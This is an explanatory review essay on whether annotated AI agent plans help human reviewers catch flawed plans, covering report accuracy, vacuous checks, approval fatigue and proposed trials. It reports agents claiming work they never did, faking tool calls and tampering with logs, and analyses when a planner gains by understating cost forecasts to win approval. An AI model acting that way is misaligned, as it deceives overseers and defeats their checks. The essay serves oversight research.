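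Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the final report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log),

where C is the share of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in the other one. Suppose the plan and the report both contain "read, write, run", but the log contains only "read, write". The result is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

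The median was zero, so reports weren't generally biased towards the plan. But the value tended to be higher when the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. By this measure, agents that abandon much of their plan tend to write reports that still resemble it.

Part of this pattern may come from the method of classification. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified plans and reports by their wording, but actions by the tool and command. If the two approaches put the same activity in different categories, the plan and report will match each other and differ from the log even when the agent did what it planned. They also caution that their result doesn't show intent.

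### From steps and reports to assumptions and budgets

This evidence concerns plan steps and final reports, and none of these studies measured how often planners misstate their assumptions or budgets. The findings apply best to statements about what the planner has already done. An agent that claims to have read files it never opened might also falsely claim to have checked that writes are frozen. A reviewer can require the planner to mark each assumption as "checked", "told" or "guessed", and then verify the "checked" ones against the trace.

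The findings apply less well to expected effects. If an agent reports that it copied all the records when it didn't, the database already shows that the report is false. When an agent predicts that it will copy them, there is no such evidence yet, so a prediction that turns out to be false could easily be an honest mistake.

The forecasting experiments suggest that inaccurate budgets come more from error than from an incentive to get plans approved. Models underestimated their token use even though no reviewer was using the forecasts to approve a plan. Some models also overestimated how long they would take, which makes a plan look worse.

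### When understatement pays

When approval depends on a plan's cost forecast, the planner has an incentive to forecast too low, as promoters of large projects may do. A company can give the planner an incentive to be honest by scoring its forecasts against the actual bills.

Suppose a plan costs 10 dollars with probability 0.8 and 40 dollars with probability 0.2, and the planner must declare a 90th percentile. The honest answer is 40 dollars, because the bill will exceed 10 dollars in one run out of five. The *quantile score*, or pinball score, sets a penalty that depends on the declared figure *q* and the actual cost *y*. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is

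- 0.9 × (*y* − *q*) if the job costs more than declared
- 0.1 × (*q* − *y*) if it costs less.

A dollar too low therefore costs nine times as much as a dollar too high. These are the expected penalties:

| Declared figure | Penalty if the job costs $10 | Penalty if the job costs $40 | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| $10 | 0 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 |

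The planner does 3.0 points better by being honest, so it gains from understating only if the lower figure raises its expected reward from approval by more than 3.0 points. Suppose approval is worth 20 points. If declaring 10 dollars raises the chance of approval from 70% to 80%, the planner gains 2 points and should stay honest. If it raises the chance to 90%, the planner gains 4 points and does better by understating. A rejected plan produces no bill and so no penalty, but accounting for this doesn't change either result.

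A small understatement adds little to the planner's expected penalty. Each dollar below 40 adds only 0.1, so if the reviewer rejects every plan above 35 dollars, the planner can state 35 and add only half a point. The company can discourage this by multiplying the penalties. It can also adjust the planner's figures for its past errors before deciding, so that the planner benefits less from understating.

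However, a deployed model receives no score as it works, so the score matters only if a developer uses it in training or a company uses it to choose between planners.

### Checks that bad work can pass

Scoring needs reliable checks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two faults that can let a check pass anything.

*Vacuity* means that a check passes when the thing it should examine is absent. One check tested whether a set of accounts balanced and whether every transaction had a category. An agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions, because zero debits equal zero credits and an empty list has no uncategorised items. Another check was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for citations to the law reports on its reference list, so it never examined invented cases attributed to any other report.

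A check on an annotated plan can pass simply because there is nothing to check. If the planner declares no assumptions, a check that no declared assumption failed will pass. Similarly, a check that every record in the new database matches its original will pass if the new database is empty. The executor can fix the database check by first requiring the new database to contain 12,000 records. Nobody knows the right number of assumptions, though, and requiring at least five would mostly produce filler. A reviewer could instead require an entry on particular subjects, such as which programs can write to the old database.

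Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such faults in their own catalogue of jobs by damaging finished work and running the checks on it. They report 47 faulty checks, all in code that had passed review and shipped, and they attribute every one to vacuity. The total counts test cases, and these didn't all involve accepting bad work:

- In 20 cases a check accepted damaged work.
- In 14 cases a check still accepted it after a partial repair.
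- In 11 cases a check reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work.
- In 2 cases a check rejected good work.

After the researchers repaired the checks, none of 209 damaged samples passed. They then tried a new kind of damage that kept the structure of the work but removed its content, as in a contract with headings but no clauses. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such samples, or 23%. The earlier result showed only that the checks could catch the kinds of damage the researchers had used when repairing them.

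*Self-attestation* means that the party being checked supplies the value the check uses. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three cases of it, separate from the 47. In one, their software recorded which check had approved each step but took the name from the check itself, so a malicious check could have given a false name.

In the migration, the executor would make this mistake if it compared the budget with the agent's own statement of what it had spent, or if it accepted the copying tool's count of 12,000 as proof that 12,000 records had arrived. Requiring a value to be present doesn't help, because a false value would pass that check. The executor has to get the spending figure and the record count from sources the agent can't alter, such as the provider's bill and a query to the new database.

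### A second model as author

A company can ask a second model to annotate the plan independently. This model should receive the request and the bare steps but not the planner's annotations, because it might just endorse them. Software can then list the differences between the two sets of annotations for the reviewer. This weakens the incentive to understate, because the second model has nothing to gain from the plan's approval unless its training rewarded approval.

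The main weakness of comparing two models' lists is that both models can make the same mistake. Suppose each model overlooks the nightly billing program in 20 of 100 plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it in about four plans. But suppose the second model overlooks it in 16 of the 20 plans where the first did. In those 16 cases, the reviewer will see two matching but incomplete lists and may take the agreement as confirmation.

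Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a critic, a second call to the same model with the same information, that could reject any proposed action. Impossible actions still ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic's rejections used up the allowed calls in 15% of runs, and none of the agents with a critic recognised an unsolvable task. A different model that could inspect the state might have done better.

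A model can also be too lenient when it judges an agent's claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether agents' logs supported the claims in their reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. Most of the logs came from Claude Code, so the model may have favoured text written by its own model family, but they didn't test this.

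Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent an agent from changing the program that checks its work. They warn that errors in the work and the check can still be related, particularly if one model wrote both. They also suggest safely adding a model's judgement to a fixed check by requiring the work to pass both. The model can then only add rejections, so no more bad work gets through than before, even if an attacker manipulates the model. However, it may reject more good work.

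Checking the annotations against different information probably helps more than checking them with a different model. For example, a second model with access to the company's billing schedule could notice that the schedule conflicts with the freeze.

### Tool definitions and logs

Software can fill in some annotations without any model by looking up each tool in the plan and copying the permissions and effects from the tool's definition. If a backup tool's definition includes permission to store a file, the planner can't leave that permission out, whether through carelessness or to make the plan look safer.

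The result is only as good as the definitions. Tool authors may omit something, as many agent skill authors do, and a definition, like the Model Context Protocol's hints, describes a tool rather than a particular step. It can state that copying requires writes to be frozen, but not whether they are frozen tonight or how often the agent will retry.

Comparing annotations with logs can expose false annotations whatever their cause, but only after the run. Logs can also be long. The median log in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions had 59 actions, and reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Checking some claims also requires a particular kind of evidence. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed searches through the test files and no test run.

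Models have trouble finding what matters in such records. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the records of 100 real coding sessions, each ending just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, even with software that organised the evidence.

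An agent may also tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Bhardwaj and colleagues make tampering easier to detect by storing a digital fingerprint of each log entry in the next one. If someone changes an earlier entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint. But the last entry, which contains the final verdict, has no later entry to hold its fingerprint, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint. The administrator therefore has to keep the latest entry's fingerprint where the agent can't reach it.

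### A record of many plans

A single bill is weak evidence of whether a forecast was honest. The planner that declares 10 dollars instead of 40 stays within its figure 80% of the time. Over 20 similar jobs, it should exceed the figure four times on average, but in about 41% of such sets it will have three or fewer overruns. A planner with accurate 90th percentiles will have four or more overruns in about 13% of sets. Twenty jobs are therefore too few to tell the two planners apart reliably.

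The record also covers only the plans that reviewers approved, since the others never ran. A planner could forecast accurately on a hundred small jobs and then understate the resources needed for a large one, where approval is worth more. Whenever the company replaces the model, it has to start a new record, because the old scores describe a different planner.

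## Do annotations help reviewers catch bad plans?

To judge whether tonight's migration plan is sound, the administrator has to use the plan's text and whatever she can check before it runs. She can't determine this from a record of earlier plans.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether annotations help with such judgements, though it used finished work rather than plans. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on the web. For four answers, they saw the ordinary record of the agent's actions, with screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Both lists linked to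 the evidence in the record. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Ordinary record | With the lists | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

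Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it barely does.

The lists didn't help people catch more errors. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both with and without the lists. They made two more correct judgements with the lists because they no longer rejected any right answers.

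The lists also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Without the lists, people who accepted a correct answer had an average confidence of 5.1, compared with 3.6 for those who accepted a wrong one. With the lists, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. The averages for wrong answers are based on only eleven missed errors in each condition.

One likely reason is that the lists repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks raised people's confidence. A planner's false annotations could also make reviewers more confident.

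The experiment can't isolate the effect of the lists, because the new display also had highlighted text, links to websites and a short summary of the agent's route. Many participants redid the task on the web, which may have reduced differences in the results. An administrator can't redo a migration that hasn't happened, but she can correct a bad assumption before it does any harm, for example by pausing the billing program.

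### Assumptions that reviewers overlook

Two earlier rounds of the same project give better reasons for listing assumptions. In the first, twelve people used Magentic-UI without the lists. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Only two people noticed its assumption that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. The record contained this information but was long and repetitive.

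In the second round, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The list took longer, at about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with seven. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made this more likely by showing little else. The same could happen with a plan that has no annotations, because "back up, copy, switch" is a reasonable process for almost any migration, including one that will lose thirty charges.

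### Reviewing before and during the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested people at the stage where an administrator would review a plan. The study gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task, and three of the plans had flaws. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the plan ran, while others had to accept it as it was. Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

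The researchers counted trust as correct if a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. Letting people edit the plan didn't improve this measure. The researchers think plausible plans misled people. Editing helped repair some flawed plans but made others worse. Being involved in the work also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions.

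The measure counted a plan as flawed even if it covered the whole task and lacked only one detail, so some of the misplaced trust may have been reasonable. This experiment tested the right stage of review, but its plans had no separate statements of assumptions or expected effects. Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment tested something like annotations at a later stage.

Pista, an agent for spreadsheets, combines parts of both. Before it starts, it shows the user its planned actions and an editable list of requirements, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses at each step to show the formula, the affected cells and the reason for the change. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 16 people did one task with Pista and another with a version of the agent that lacked these features.

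People explained the agent's work in more detail after using Pista, and the difference was statistically significant, but their results hardly changed. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, and completed 53% of the subtasks with it and 50% without. The count of problems includes some that the software pointed out, and nobody had planted them, so it's unclear how many there were to find. Only nine of the 16 participants used the list of requirements. One participant trusted Pista more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That would be sensible if Pista's agent were more reliable, but both versions used the same agent.

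### Where a review breaks down

An experiment with planted defects shows more precisely where annotations might help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could reread the requirements at any time.

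They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what people did in each case:

- In 65 cases, they did more than run the supplied checks.
- In 40 cases, they examined a risk that mattered for the task.
- In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
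- In 30 cases, they recognised what the evidence meant, and in 26 of these they fixed the defect. They fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

The biggest drop-off was between doing any check and doing a relevant one. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

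An annotation could supply that test. If the planner declares "a charge followed by an equal refund leaves a balance of zero", the reviewer doesn't have to think of the case herself, and she knows what the answer should be. Knowing the answer also matters, because in five cases people produced the revealing evidence and misread it. But an agent that leaves refunds out of the code may also leave them out of the annotation. The participants already had the written requirements, so an annotation that only repeated them would probably have added little.

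Scrutiny also faded quickly after the agent made an obvious mistake. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

### Do people read permission screens?

Permission lists are the annotations that ordinary people see most often. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory to test whether users read the lists. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

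Those early screens appeared before the user had seen the app do anything. The requests that replaced them in Android 6 appear while the app is running, and the user can refuse one and keep using the app. Bonné and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks after this change and found that participants granted 84% of requests. Participants often based their decision on whether they expected the app to need that permission.

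People could now judge a request against what they were doing, which was harder when apps listed their permissions at installation. This supports placing each permission beside the step that needs it. But the researchers didn't plant any harmful requests, so the 84% figure doesn't show whether people refused the right ones. Few people seem to review permissions later. In a survey reported in *PrivacyAssist* (2026), 19.2% said they regularly checked their apps' permissions.

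Agents' approval requests are often less informative than Android's. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how agent products ask for approval. Users see the most information when they approve a whole plan or a file edit. The most common request is to approve a single command, and it usually shows only that command.

A short command can still be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents working with files, and user review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the approval request was uninformative because it showed the command instead of its effects. An accurate expected effect, such as "deletes 14 files outside the project", would have given the user something to object to.

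### Approval fatigue

In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Some of these 80 were also among the 31 reports with uninformative requests. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests with less attention as the number of requests grows.

Most of the measured evidence concerns people's reviewing habits. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read agents' requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so it is poor evidence of growing trust. But automatic approval doesn't always mean people have stopped supervising. Anthropic's data on its own agents suggest that experienced users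 approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

A high approval rate doesn't measure fatigue either. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. A tired reviewer who approves everything has almost the same rate but misses both harmful requests. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to plant harmful requests at different points in a session and see whether people catch fewer of the later ones, which none of these studies did.

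Turan instead assumed a rate of fatigue and calculated its consequences. In the simulation that Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes, a reviewer who has already judged ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests she can judge before she tires. If *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous request up to that point. After 60 requests her chance of catching one is 30%, and after 65 it settles at 20%.

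Turan applied this rule to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Software scored each action's risk and sent the riskier ones to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among dozens of harmless ones.

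Turan stresses that no people took part and that the result follows from the assumed curve. He also labelled two thirds of the actions dangerous, an unusually high share. A fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin's participants missed almost half of the wrong answers in a one-hour session. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also used simulated reviewers, and its ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed fatigue rate.

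An annotated plan could reduce fatigue by replacing dozens of requests with one decision, but reviewers could also tire of reading the annotations. If a plan has forty annotations and thirty-nine are routine, the reviewer may give the other one as little attention as she would give the fortieth request. Offering better choices can also help. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a prompt that offered narrower permissions led people to grant them 3.5 times as often as the ordinary prompt did.

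### The case for and against

None of these experiments compared how many planted flaws reviewers caught in the same plan with and without annotations, before anyone carried it out. The arguments for and against annotations therefore rely on results from related tasks.

One argument for annotations is that they direct reviewers' attention. The aquarium task supports this, since most people overlooked assumptions that a short list would have shown them. In the controlled experiment, though, people with such a list seemed to catch errors faster but didn't catch more of them.

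The better argument for annotations is that software can test them. A program can measure the free disk space or look for new entries in the transaction log every time, even if the administrator never reads those lines. In tests of CGAP and SpecMonitor, enforced preconditions and rules prevented errors in agents' work. This benefit is limited to statements that a program can check against a source the planner doesn't control.

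However, annotations can reassure people without good reason. People who missed errors were more confident, which is direct evidence of this, though the sample was small. A plan also looks more careful when every step has an assumption and an expected effect, whether or not these are right.

Annotations also lengthen the text. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants found the amount of material overwhelming even with the new display. In the migration, the annotations are longer than the three steps they describe. A reviewer with ten minutes may spend them all confirming the listed items and have no time to look for anything else.

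The third objection is that a list can anchor the reviewer on its contents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. It also cites developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, although agents in Sharma and Shah's tests often skipped steps they had declared. A reviewer who reads "writes are frozen, disk space is sufficient" may check both and never ask which other programs use the database.

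Nobody measured that effect in these experiments, and it may not always occur. Two of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants became suspicious when the list of assumptions was very short. A company could also reduce the risk by having the administrator write down her own concerns before she opens the planner's list. People may resist the extra effort. Sabouri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people think harder reduced their overreliance on AI, but participants preferred the less demanding systems.

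Annotations are therefore most likely to help reviewers when a person or program can test a statement independently and with little effort. Ticks supplied by the planner are likely to hinder them. A display could instead show the source and time of each check, such as "no new log entries, read from the database at 1:55", and put unchecked assumptions at the top.

### A trial that would decide it

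A decisive trial would use plans that nobody has carried out yet, with known flaws, and reviewers who do this kind of work. Every plan would exist in four versions:

| Version | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare | The steps |
| Padded | The steps, with an equally long description that adds no assumptions, effects, permissions or budget |
| Annotated | The steps and the planner's own annotations |
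| Checked | The same annotations, with the results of independent software tests |

The padded version helps show whether an effect comes from the annotations or from the document being longer and looking more careful. Parkinson and colleagues used a similar control when they labelled tools with response times. A language model should write the annotations, because annotations polished by researchers might be better than those reviewers would see at work.

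Each reviewer would see only one version of each plan, because someone who has found a flaw in one version will remember it when reading another. Researchers would assign the versions at random. All reviewers would get the same background material, such as the company's billing schedule and the scripts the agent will run, so that they could find every flaw whichever version they read.

The flaws should be of three kinds. A flaw is *exposed* if an annotation states the weak point, such as an assumption that writes are frozen when the schedule shows that the shop takes orders all night. It is *omitted* if the annotations don't mention the problem, and *misstated* if an annotation is false, such as a claim that the agent needs only read access when its script logs in with the administrator's password. Some flaws should involve excessive permissions, and others missing steps or bad budgets.

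Separating the kinds matters because annotations could help with one and hurt with another. Suppose reviewers of bare plans catch 40% of both exposed and omitted flaws. With annotations, they catch 60% of the exposed ones but, because of anchoring, only 30% of the omitted ones. If *p* is the share of flaws that are exposed, annotations help overall only if

20*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be more than one third. The same display would then be useful with a thorough planner and harmful with a careless one. Leaving out misstated flaws keeps this sum simple, but they would raise the threshold if false annotations reassured people.

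A reviewer should get credit for a catch only if she names the flaw, because someone who rejects every plan would otherwise score perfectly. The researchers would also record how many sound plans she rejected, how long she took and how confident she was.

The trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Suppose reviewers catch 54% of flaws in bare plans, about the rate in Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment, and annotations raise that to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 165 judgements of flawed plans in each version, compared with 24 in that experiment. They would need more if each reviewer judges several plans, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judges eight flawed plans and the correlation between her judgements is 0.1, each version needs about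 280 judgements, or 35 reviewers, and the four versions together need 140 reviewers.

To compare the three kinds of flaw separately, each reviewer would have to judge eight plans with each kind, or 24 flawed plans. These should be a minority, because people who expect flaws in half the plans will read more carefully than they do at work. If a quarter of the plans are flawed, each reviewer judges 96, which takes eight hours at five minutes per plan. Spreading the flawed plans evenly over those hours would also show how detection changes as real reviewers tire, which the approval studies don't measure.

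Researchers could first run the trial cheaply with language models as reviewers, to find out which flaws are too easy or too hard to catch. The results might not apply to people, since the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested was much more lenient than their human reader.
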